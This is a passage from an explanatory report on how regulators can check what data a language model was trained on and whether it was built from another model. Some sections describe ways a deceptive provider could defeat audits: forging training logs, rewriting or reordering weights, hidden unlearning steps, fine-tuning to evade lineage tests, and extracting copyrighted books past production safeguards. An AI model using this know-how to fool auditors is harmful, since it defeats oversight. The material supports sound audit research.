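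Results for one method, ReCaLL, show how much the choice of non-members can matter. ReCaLL measures how much the model's predictions change when the tester puts some non-member text in front of the page. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) reports that it averaged an AUC of 0.85 across four models on WikiMIA's 32-word extracts. On OLMo-Detect it averaged 0.46, worse than guessing. The models differ, so the comparison isn't exact. But when Shi and colleagues undid their own matching and kept the models the same, some AUCs rose and others fell, by up to 0.42. An investigator therefore can't correct a result from a badly matched benchmark by subtracting a fixed amount.

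### Why a membership test cannot prove use

Researchers can use better benchmarks to measure how well a test works on OLMo 2, but a court or regulator wants to know how often it would give a false positive on the model under investigation. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can work out this rate for a commercial model.

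They start from what a false positive means. The accuser wants to reject the hypothesis that the provider trained without the disputed text. To do that, the accuser must show that such a model would very rarely have produced the observed result:

false-positive rate = probability that the test flags the text, given a model trained without it

To measure this directly, the accuser would have to retrain the provider's model many times without the text. But they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and they couldn't afford the computing power.

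Accusers can therefore run the test on substitute texts that the provider can't have used, such as articles published later, but this brings back the problem of dates. Choosing articles from just before and just after the provider's stated cutoff reduces the difference in dates, but it restricts the test to a narrow period, and the provider may have collected that source a year before the cutoff. Even well-matched non-members show only how the model treats other texts. The model might by chance give an unusually low loss to the disputed text without having been trained on it, and testing other texts, however many, wouldn't reveal this.

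An author's unpublished drafts are a cleverer substitute, but they can mislead. The reasoning is that if the model predicts the published version much better than drafts of similar quality, the published version was presumably in the training data. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have published *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. If a provider removes every line of the novels from its data but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites, its model will still predict "Harry Potter" far better than "Leo Osborne", because publication changed the rest of the web. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a novel is weak evidence that the novel was in its training data.

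The experiment by Banaei and colleagues confirms that this is a practical problem. Adding many scientific papers to the training data also made it easier for the model to predict papers from the same source that had been left out. That shift was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper. An accuser who compared the suspect model with an older one would find apparent evidence of training on papers that nobody had used.

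The argument against treating a membership score as proof is convincing, but a high score from a well-matched test is still a reasonable ground for demanding the provider's records.

### Marks planted before training

Zhang and colleagues allow three exceptions, in which an accuser can bound the false-positive rate without retraining anything. The simplest is a random mark that the owner plants before publishing. A newspaper could draw a nine-digit number at random for each article and hide it in the page's code, where only automated scrapers will pick it up. Later it measures the model's loss on the real number and on the numbers it might have drawn instead, and ranks them. If N numbers were equally likely and the newspaper counts a place in the top k as a positive, then

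false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

If a model was trained without the mark, at most k of the N numbers can be in its top k. The newspaper drew its number independently of how the provider trained the model, so the chance that it drew one of those k is at most k/N. With 1,000 possible marks and a place in the top ten, the bound is 1%. It holds however the provider trained the model, and the newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the other training data.

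The mark must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere, and the owner must be able to show that they chose it at random before publication. The bound covers only false accusations, so the test can still miss data that was used. A number that appears once in the training data may leave too weak a trace to find, and a provider that cleans its data may delete hidden text. The method can't help with books and articles published before people began planting marks.

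A watermark is a statistical pattern spread through a text's wording. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then has a language model write or rephrase the text with a slight preference for green. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference, and the owner can calculate how likely the excess of green words would be by chance. In one passage from Zhang and colleagues, 28 words are green where a human writer would average about nine, which has a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ by chance. They report that the method works when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. That share is realistic for fine-tuning, but in a pre-training mix of 6 trillion tokens like Olmo 3's, it would be 300 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has published.

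### Testing a whole collection

A pirated library contains thousands of books, and weak evidence from many of them can add up. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, a single document was usually undetectable, but 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, at a 5% false-positive rate. It took 14 pairs with a reference model that the institute had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only the public checkpoint from before the last training stage.

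These numbers depend on how well the books are matched. For each book in the library, the regulator needs a similar book that it knows the provider didn't use. If the unused books differ from the library's in subject or fame, a larger collection makes the regulator more confident in a wrong answer, because the random noise averages out while the systematic difference remains.

A publisher could create proper pairs in advance by writing two equally good versions of a sentence in each article and choosing which to print by coin flip. Anyone who quotes the article will quote the printed version, so a positive result would show that the provider trained on the article or on quotations from it. That may be enough for a copyright dispute, but it wouldn't show that the provider had scraped the publisher's own site.

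### Evidence in the tokenizer

Examining a model's tokenizer, the table used to split text into tokens, offers a way to check for particular data without the expense of retraining. To build a tokenizer, developers start with single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A string that is rare elsewhere becomes a token only if it was common in the text used to build the tokenizer. For example, OpenAI's tokenizers contain the token "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data.

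Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, tested whether a particular dataset had been used to train a tokenizer. They built many tokenizers with and without the disputed dataset, found the tokens that tended to appear only when it was included, and checked how many of these were in the suspect tokenizer. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the test had an AUC of 0.771. A faster version that builds only one comparison tokenizer reached 0.740. Larger datasets were easier to detect.

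Tokenizers take so little compute to train that an investigator can produce the comparison cases that Zhang and colleagues say are out of reach for a full model. The investigator still has to guess what other data the provider used, and a wrong guess would distort the comparison. Many providers publish their tokenizers even when they keep the weights secret, because customers pay by the token.

This evidence is about the tokenizer's training data, though, which may differ from the model's. OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, and a company can adopt another company's tokenizer without using the data it was trained on. A developer can also delete rare tokens, which partly hides the evidence but makes the tokenizer less efficient.

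### Getting the model to reproduce the text

A tester with only an interface can give the model the start of a document and see how closely its continuation matches the original. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) do this many times for each document and measure how much of the real continuation is covered by runs of words (n-grams) that also appear in the outputs. On WikiMIA, their method had an AUC of 0.64 for a version of GPT-3.5, against 0.55 for an earlier text-only test, though they acknowledge that the benchmark's dates may distort the results. Yi and Li sample one word at a time and give credit for near-synonyms, which raised scores considerably. Their new benchmark for recent commercial models may have the same date problem, because it compares articles about 2015 and 2016 with articles about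 2025.

Partial overlap is hard to interpret because a good model will guess some phrases correctly. Long exact overlap is stronger evidence, and is another of the exceptions that Zhang and colleagues allow. Suppose a model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.3, which is generous for a novel it was not trained on. Its chance of producing 50 particular tokens in a row is 0.3⁵⁰, or less than one in 10²⁶. To reproduce them more often than not, it needs an average probability of nearly 0.99 per token. Zhang and colleagues express the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Nobody can count the plausible continuations, but a long and distinctive passage has so many that the error rate is close to zero. The tester has to keep the prompt short, or the model may copy from it.

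Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, applied this reasoning to books. A tester who has the weights can calculate the probability of the exact continuation without generating it thousands of times. The researchers found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised some books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Even the largest models memorised far less of most of the books tested.

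Commercial models reproduce books too, despite their filters. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports thousands of words of nearly exact text from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* for all four models tested. The longest unbroken passages were:

| Model | Longest nearly exact passage, in words |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 9,070 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6,658 |
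| Grok 3 (xAI) | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 821 |

GPT-4.1 may have memorised less of the book, or its safeguards may have stopped it sooner, and an outsider who can only use the interface can't easily tell which. A book's fame probably affects the result as well. Grok 3 produced about 3,700 words, or 1.3%, of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer novel.

Most training data can't be extracted like this. Hayes and colleagues tried it on the texts that LiRA had correctly identified as training data with the most confidence, and could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. The easiest one would have taken a tester about 230,000 attempts. Extraction works well for famous books and widely copied articles but poorly for the photographer's blog or the patient's letter, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that a provider left a text out of training.

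### GEMA v OpenAI

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court relied on reproduced text as evidence. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics largely word for word. The court compared the output with the originals and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, which is an informal version of the argument from the number of plausible continuations.

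Beyond its finding about training, the court held that the lyrics were in the weights in a reproducible form, and that this was itself a copy under German copyright law. In the court's view, the exception for text and data mining didn't apply because it permits copying works to analyse them, not the lasting storage of whole works in a model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in the answers, rejecting its argument that users were responsible because they had written the prompts. The judgment was open to appeal.

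The High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about weights a week earlier, in Getty's case against Stability AI. The courts disagreed somewhat about the law, but they also had different evidence. GEMA could show the lyrics on the screen, while Getty had no near-exact copies of its photographs.

A model's ability to reproduce song lyrics does not show where OpenAI got them. The words of a hit song are on many websites, some licensed and some not, and the model's output is the same whichever one OpenAI scraped. A regulator enforcing a rule that training data must come from lawful sources, such as China's rule, would still have to find out the source from the provider's records or staff.

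## Can anyone show that data was left out?

Good evidence that a model trained on even one pirated book can refute a provider's claim that it used none, but a clean test result can't confirm the claim, because membership tests miss most documents that appeared in training only once.

A regulator can learn more when the claim covers a whole collection. Suppose it starts with a 50% estimate that the provider trained on the collection. If the provider passes a test as good as the one with 13 matched pairs in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the regulator should lower that estimate to about 17%. But a provider that took only 20 books from a library of thousands would probably pass too.

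Whether a text was "left out" also depends on how membership in the training data is defined. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) counts a text as a member if it shares a run of n tokens with the training data. If n is the length of the whole text, only an exact copy counts, while a smaller n also catches partial copies. As the title indicates, a model can complete a text word for word even if the text was not a member under the definition used. A provider might delete every full copy of a news article, keep hundreds of pages that quote parts of it, and honestly report that it excluded the article.

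### The forging argument

European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, which raises the question of how a company could prove that its model no longer depends on someone's record. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that neither the model's weights nor a training log can prove this.

Their argument starts from a single training step. The developer takes a batch of b examples and computes a gradient for each one, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises as the weights change. The developer then moves the weights against the average gradient:

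new weights = old weights − learning rate × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) ÷ b

The examples in a batch affect the new weights only through the average of their gradients. In a toy model with a single weight w, the loss on an example y is ½(w − y)², so the gradient is w − y. If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, a batch containing the examples 2 and 6 has gradients of −2 and −6, which average −4, and the weight moves to 0.4. A batch containing 3 and 5 also moves it to 0.4, because its gradients have the same average.

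Suppose the provider had no right to use the 6. Nobody can tell from a weight of 0.4 whether the provider used it. A log may not help either, because the provider can write down "3 and 5", and an inspector who repeats the step with those numbers will get the recorded result.

In a real model, the substitute batch has to reproduce the average gradient for billions of weights at once. Large batches make this easier, since the averages of large random samples tend to be close together. If σ² is the total variance of the update from a single example, then

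probability that a batch's update is at least ε from the expected update ≤ σ² ÷ (b × ε²)

Doubling the batch size halves this bound. Different chips round numbers differently, so an inspector has to tolerate small discrepancies, and the forger needs only an approximate match. Thudi and colleagues prove that for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of some larger one that a provider could pass off as an entirely different dataset. The proof assumes the provider can choose the batch size and draw unlimited fresh data. It shows that such datasets exist, but not that any particular provider's dataset is one of them.

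They also tried forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. To hide a record, they drew many batches without it and kept the one that produced weights closest to those recorded. With batches of 1,000 images, the discrepancy was about 0.000001. They conclude that a provider can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed, and that outsiders must be able to check that the provider followed it.

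### Forging is hard in practice

An inspector can notice a discrepancy as small as 0.000001 if ordinary rounding errors are smaller. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured those errors by repeating training steps on several kinds of network, including transformers, which large language models use. The discrepancies from existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger. An inspector who sets the tolerance at the level of the measured rounding errors would therefore catch the forgeries.

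Baluta and colleagues had proposed a stricter check with no tolerance, since the same software on the same hardware can reproduce a result exactly. They proved that existing methods can't pass it. Suliman and colleagues consider the check unrealistic as a general rule because the inspector often won't have the original hardware.

For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues express the search for an exact forgery as a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but most are not valid data. For example, an image can't have a pixel value of 4,000 when the maximum is 255. They conjecture that finding a valid solution is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this with bounds showing that very little of the space of possible data would produce nearly the same update. The toy model was easy to forge because it had only one weight.

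These replies are convincing against the known attacks, but they rely on an unproven conjecture. *The Measure of Deception* also covers only a substitution within one step, and leaves open whether a forger could deviate at one step and correct for it later.

The replies all assume that the inspector has the checkpoints and the batches, so they help an importing regulator less than they might seem to. A regulator with only the final weights has no training steps to repeat, so the original argument still applies. Even a perfect log covers only the training after its first entry. Suliman and colleagues note that the initial weights must be random for a verified log to prove what data the provider used. Otherwise, the provider could train on the pirated books first and start the log afterwards.

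### Rewritten data

A provider can also have another model paraphrase or summarise the pirated books, train on the result, and truthfully say that none of the books is in its training data. Whether this breaks a rule depends on the rule's wording. A ban on using patients' diagnoses without consent would presumably cover a diagnosis however it was worded. If a rule banned training on particular books, the provider could argue that it trained on something else, although it had to copy the books to rewrite them.

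Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, tested how well paraphrasing hides the source. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on text from five sources, including Wikipedia and PubMed, and fine-tuned other copies on paraphrases of the same text. They then ran nine membership tests using the original wording. The strongest test, which used a reference model, gave these results across the five sources:

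| Fine-tuning data | Original texts identified, at a 1% false-positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| Original text | 12–20% |
| Paraphrases | 3–8% |
| Paraphrases without names, numbers or dates | 1–6% |

These figures are for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of new weights and leaving the old ones unchanged. When the researchers updated all the weights, paraphrasing hid much less, and the tests still had an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8.

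Paraphrasing didn't seem to make the training less useful. AI judges scored answers from the models trained on paraphrases at an average of 52.8 out of 100, compared with 49.5 for those trained on the originals and 47.8 for the model before fine-tuning. The differences are small, so they are weak evidence of how much any of the models learned.

Facts may survive paraphrasing better than wording does. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, includes some trained on paraphrased biographies and exam questions. These models did no better than guessing on the original exam questions, but they were still 89% accurate when asked to choose between possible personal details. The result depended on the test format, and the smaller, one-billion-parameter model couldn't produce the details in its own words.

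A regulator looking for rewritten data should ask the model about facts that appear only in the suspected source. Mapmakers have added invented streets to their maps to catch copyists, and an invented detail in a reference book might work the same way. A nine-digit number hidden in a web page's code probably wouldn't, because the page can be paraphrased without it. A careful provider could also have names and dates removed during paraphrasing, but the model would then learn less.

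### Testing a filter by retraining

Some exclusion claims are about what the model should not know. A provider may say, for example, that it filtered dangerous biology out of its training data so that the model can't help anyone make a weapon. A regulator with the weights can test whether the model has that knowledge, and how easily someone could add it if it doesn't.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats. Their strong filter dropped any document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. For comparison, they trained an otherwise similar model without the filter.

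The effect of filtering was measured with exam questions about related but non-hazardous biology. The filtered models did worse on these than the unfiltered one. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no measurable loss of general ability.

A model might have learned the material and still score low, so the researchers also fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores. The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

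The computing needed to undo data filtering costs little in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins from the training data of models that work with protein sequences instead of text. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, with larger effects in larger models. Fine-tuning on the removed families restored the lost performance, and the computing cost $47 to $79 even for the largest model, which has three billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available. O'Brien and colleagues think the dataset may be the real obstacle. The questions and documents they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

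### Filtering and unlearning

A provider can also train on everything and then try to remove the dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Unlike filtering, which keeps the documents out of training, unlearning usually adjusts a finished model until it stops showing what it learned from them. Much of that knowledge can remain in the weights, so *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) distinguishes forgetting that a little retraining reverses from forgetting that lasts.

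In principle, the speed of learning during fine-tuning could distinguish a model that has unlearned data from one that never saw it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares models of 1.8 billion parameters after fine-tuning on medical text. To reach the same level of knowledge, a model trained without the medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, and one trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many. The unlearned model's loss fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. A 1.5-fold difference is small, though, for a regulator that doesn't know how fast that particular model should learn.

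Unlearning may also leave detectable marks. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to tell unlearned models from their originals, with more than 90% accuracy even on questions unrelated to the removed subject. Access to the weights helps, because the model's internal activity is more revealing than its text. In their tests of one unlearning method, classification from text alone was 96% accurate on a model with 34 billion parameters, but 54% accurate on one with seven billion, where guessing would give 50%.

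These experiments compared each unlearned model with its original, not with a filtered model, so they don't show that the classifier can tell filtering from unlearning. A trace of unlearning also doesn't contradict a provider's claim to have filtered its data. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining filtering with a safeguard added after training protected a model better than either did alone, so a conscientious provider might well do both.

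Evidence of exactly what the provider removed would be more telling. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that an investigator may be able to infer which items a provider targeted even when the model no longer gives the answers. If one of those items is a pirated book, the provider would need to explain why it removed it, since it would have little reason to unlearn a book it had never used. Regulators should also keep copies of earlier versions of a model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes how an investigator with access to a model from before and after a deletion can extract some of the deleted data, even if the provider retrained the model from scratch without it.

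### What a passed test supports

A model that answers the biology questions badly and relearns the subject slowly has low capability in that subject, at least under the kind of fine-tuning the regulator tried. This doesn't prove that the provider left the documents out.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives a clear counterexample. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. With about one billion parameters, this model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, while a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. A provider that did this would break a rule against training on the removed documents, yet pass the relearning test more easily than a provider that obeyed the rule.

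The speed of relearning also depends on things other than the data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rewrote the weights in mathematically equivalent ways, which left every answer the same but changed how the models responded to fine-tuning. These are the median numbers of updates that each model needed to reach 60% accuracy on the questions used for fine-tuning:

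| Model | Original weights | Rewritten weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered | 150 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 125 | 225 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights were written. That seems too strong, because their runs lasted only 293 updates, compared with 10,000 steps in the original study. Even with its weights rewritten, the filtered model scored 54% on questions held back from fine-tuning, while the original unfiltered model scored 60%. But they do show that a provider can change the speed of relearning without changing its data. Rewriting the weights can't hide knowledge that the model already shows in its answers, so a deceptive provider would have to suppress those answers as well.

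An importing regulator would also lack an unfiltered model for comparison, which all these studies had, because normally only the provider could train one. The researchers used theirs to see how well the filtered model would have done without the filter, and so when it had caught up. Without one, a regulator can't easily tell whether a model learns biology slowly because the provider filtered its data or because it learns everything slowly.

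Failing the test doesn't prove that the provider lied, either. A filter that looks for key terms will miss documents that use other words, and a model can learn much of the relevant biology from textbooks that nobody meant to exclude. The regulator can act on the failure anyway if the rule limits what the model can do, but if the rule bans particular documents, the regulator still has to find out whether the provider used them.

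## Can you tell whether a model was built from another model's weights?

Training on one document changes billions of weights very slightly, which makes the document hard to detect. A parent model is much easier to detect, because a provider that builds on another developer's model starts with all of its weights. Identifying the parent matters for rules on training, since a model inherits what its parent learned from forbidden data. For example, a provider can truthfully say that it trained on no pirated books even if the parent's developer trained on thousands.

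Public records are a poor guide to whether one model was built from another. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, lets uploaders name a model's parent, but this is optional and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models there have no documented parent.

### Why descendants stay close to their parent

Before pre-training, the developer sets the model's weights to random numbers, which training then adjusts. Two developers who start from different random numbers end up with very different weights, even if they use the same data and code. One reason is that the order of a model's neurons is arbitrary. A neuron is a small unit that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes on a result. If neuron 12 in one model responds to French text, the most similar neuron in an independently trained model might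 be number 3,000.

Fine-tuning starts with the parent's neurons in place and moves their weights in small steps, so neuron 12 usually keeps its position and most of its function. The simplest test for descent therefore compares weights at the same positions in both models, using cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a and b are the two lists of weights, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. Identical lists score 1. Most weight matrices contain about as many positive numbers as negative ones, so for unrelated models the positive and negative products in the numerator nearly cancel. The score is then typically about 1/√n in size, where n is the number of weights in each list. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is about 0.0002.

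### Comparing weights directly

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 2 with six of its descendants. Similarity stayed above 0.99 for the three trained on up to 1.8 billion further tokens. It was 0.93 after 13 billion tokens and 0.51 after about 700 billion. Even 0.51 is strong evidence of descent, since unrelated pairs in the study averaged 0.034.

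The comparison requires only a small part of the model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of a roughly 15-gigabyte model, always from the same positions, and combines direct comparison with three other measures. They tested it on 15 models with well-documented origins, checking each against eight possible parents. It identified all 13 true parent-child pairs and flagged none of the 107 unrelated pairs. Those pairs involve only 15 models, so the false-positive rate could still be a few per cent.

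Direct comparison also works on merged models, which developers make by roughly averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models. If the parents A and B share a base model, then

merged − base ≈ α × (A − base) + β × (B − base)

and an investigator can solve for the proportions α and β. Subtracting the base is essential because A and B are otherwise so similar that the calculation can't separate them. For one merge with a published recipe, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions to within 0.011.

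Comparing weights directly does not work after pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting neurons or layers, because the remaining weights are no longer in the same positions as in the original. Tang and colleagues measured similarities of only 0.02 to 0.03 between Llama 2 and its pruned descendants.

### Features that survive reordering

A deceptive provider can also hide a model's origin by reordering its neurons. Moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the model's answers unchanged and requires no training. When Tang and colleagues reordered the neurons throughout Llama 3.1, its measured similarity to the original fell to 0.04.

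Some combinations of weights stay the same under reordering. In the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, two matrices Q and K affect the result only through the product QKᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Reordering multiplies each of them by a matrix P for which PPᵀ = 1, so P drops out:

(QP)(KP)ᵀ = QPPᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ

HuRef, a 2024 method, compares products of this kind. In the version Tang and colleagues tested, the similarity score stayed at 1.00 after reordering but fell to 0.02 after heavy further training, in the descendant with 700 billion additional tokens.

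### A test with an exact error rate

All these scores need a threshold, and the choice of threshold determines how often the test makes false accusations. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to calculate the false-positive rate exactly. They test the hypothesis that two models started from independent random numbers:

1. Measure how similar model A is to model B.
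2. Shuffle A's neurons at random and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat this T times and count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to B as the real A.

p-value = (1 + that count) ÷ (T + 1)

The p-value is the probability of a match at least this good if the models are independent. The calculation assumes that A's starting weights had no preferred order and that training treated all neurons alike, which is true of the usual methods. Under these assumptions, the developer was just as likely to get any shuffled version of A as the real one. Shuffling produces the comparison models with very little computation, whereas for membership tests an accuser would have to retrain the model many times to find the false-positive rate. Only one of the two models has to meet the assumptions, so a developer can test a rival's model against its own without trusting the rival.

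With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01. A faster version of the test pairs each neuron in A with the most similar available neuron in B and checks whether the paired neurons are in the same position. In a layer of ten neurons, two unrelated models would line up perfectly by chance about once in 3.6 million cases (10 factorial). Real layers have thousands of neurons, and the test combines the evidence from all layers.

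Zhu and colleagues ran this test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. The p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for all 69 related pairs. They also showed that Miqu, a leaked model from the company Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2.

To check that shared training data alone doesn't produce a positive result, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different starting weights. Four versions of the test, each applied at four points in training, gave p-values from 0.027 to 0.93, about what chance would produce. The training runs stopped at 18 billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial model is trained on.

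A provider can defeat this test by reordering the neurons after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues designed another that withstands this. In many models, each neuron multiplies two values, called "gate" and "up", that it calculates with separate weights. The test pairs the two models' neurons by their gate values, pairs them again by their up values, and checks whether the pairings agree. Reordering moves both values together, so it can't break the agreement. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread out as real p-values would be. It also detected descent after the researchers replaced a layer's neurons with new ones trained from scratch to do the same job.

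The test can also compare models of different sizes. Meta had said it made two small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues identified which of the larger model's layers each small model had probably come from. But a positive result doesn't show how two models are related. Model A could descend from model B, B from A, or both from a third model.

### Comparing internal activity

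Another family of tests runs the same texts through both models and compares their activations, the numbers that the neurons produce. One prominent method, REEF, checks whether texts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect the result, and the method still works well after further training.

Unrelated models also get high scores. At its usual threshold of 0.5, REEF flagged all 672 unrelated pairs in Tang and colleagues' study. Part of the problem is statistical. With 200 texts and 8,192 activations for each, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, and a standard correction reduced this to 0.001. Unrelated language models still scored 0.61 to 0.80 after the correction, probably because models trained on similar text learn to represent it in similar ways. A higher threshold would help, but not enough, because one small model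 from Alibaba's Qwen family resembled a separately trained Qwen model more closely than it resembled its own fine-tuned version.

Tang and colleagues propose TrFP, which measures how much each layer changes the activations it receives. It made no errors on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, though all of these came from only seven model families. This table compares it with three of the earlier tests:

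| | Direct comparison | HuRef products | REEF | TrFP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Related pairs identified | 91.7% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Similarity after 700 billion more tokens | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similarity after pruning to 1.3 billion parameters and retraining | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Similarity after reordering | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
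| Lowest similarity between a merged model and a parent | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The researchers also fine-tuned two models to evade TrFP. This worked on texts the evader knew, but similarity stayed above 0.5 on texts the investigator kept secret. A regulator that uses such a test should therefore not publish its test texts.

### Tests that need only an interface

Simply comparing two models' outputs is an unreliable way to tell whether one was built from the other's weights. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of the first Llama, which was trained independently, than to those of CodeLlama, which was built from Llama 2.

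*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another by looking for unusual mistakes they share. It uses multiple-choice questions on which the suspected parent confidently picks the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, and few unrelated models pick that answer. Teachers use similar reasoning when two students hand in the same strange wrong answer. In one demonstration with 40 questions, a fine-tuned descendant gave the parent's answer on 39, and an unrelated model did so on 10.

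Across 770 pairs of models, the method identified 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. If a regulator initially puts the probability of descent at 50%, a positive result raises it to about 99% and a negative result lowers it to about 11%. Either result is far more informative than a typical membership test on a single document. These figures assume that the provider isn't trying to evade the test, for example by detecting the questions and changing the answers. The investigator also needs the parent model's probabilities for each answer, so the parent must be open-weight or its developer must cooperate.

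A regulator often has no particular parent in mind. If it tests a model against 37 possible parents, each with an independent 1% chance of a false match, it has about a 31% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) find the candidate whose outputs are closest to the tested model's and check whether it is closer than chance would explain. If it is, they add it to a list of ancestors and repeat the check on the remaining candidates until none passes. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96% of cases and listed 2.1 models on average. All the models had at most three billion parameters.

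Qiu and colleagues prove a limit on how often the method misses a true ancestor. This guarantee doesn't rule out false positives, because a model could stand out just for having trained on similar data. The researchers suggest using the list for screening before experts look more closely.

None of these methods can show that a model has no parent, because they compare it with known candidates and the provider might have started from an unreleased or stolen model. Weight comparisons also miss models that learned from another model's outputs without sharing its weights.

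### South Korea's contest

In January 2026, disputes over whether models were built from other models' weights affected who received government money in South Korea. The government had launched a contest in June 2025 to develop a domestic AI model, and had chosen five teams to receive computing power, data and money for hiring. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the contest's total budget at about $350 million. The rules made models fine-tuned from foreign ones ineligible for the funding, but a team could still sell such a model.

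One of the five, the start-up Upstage, presented Solar Open, a 100-billion-parameter model, on 30 December 2025. Two days later Ko Seokhyun, the head of another Korean start-up, Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that his main evidence was that the two models' LayerNorm weights were 96.8% similar. LayerNorm is a step that keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range, and its weights set the scale of each number.

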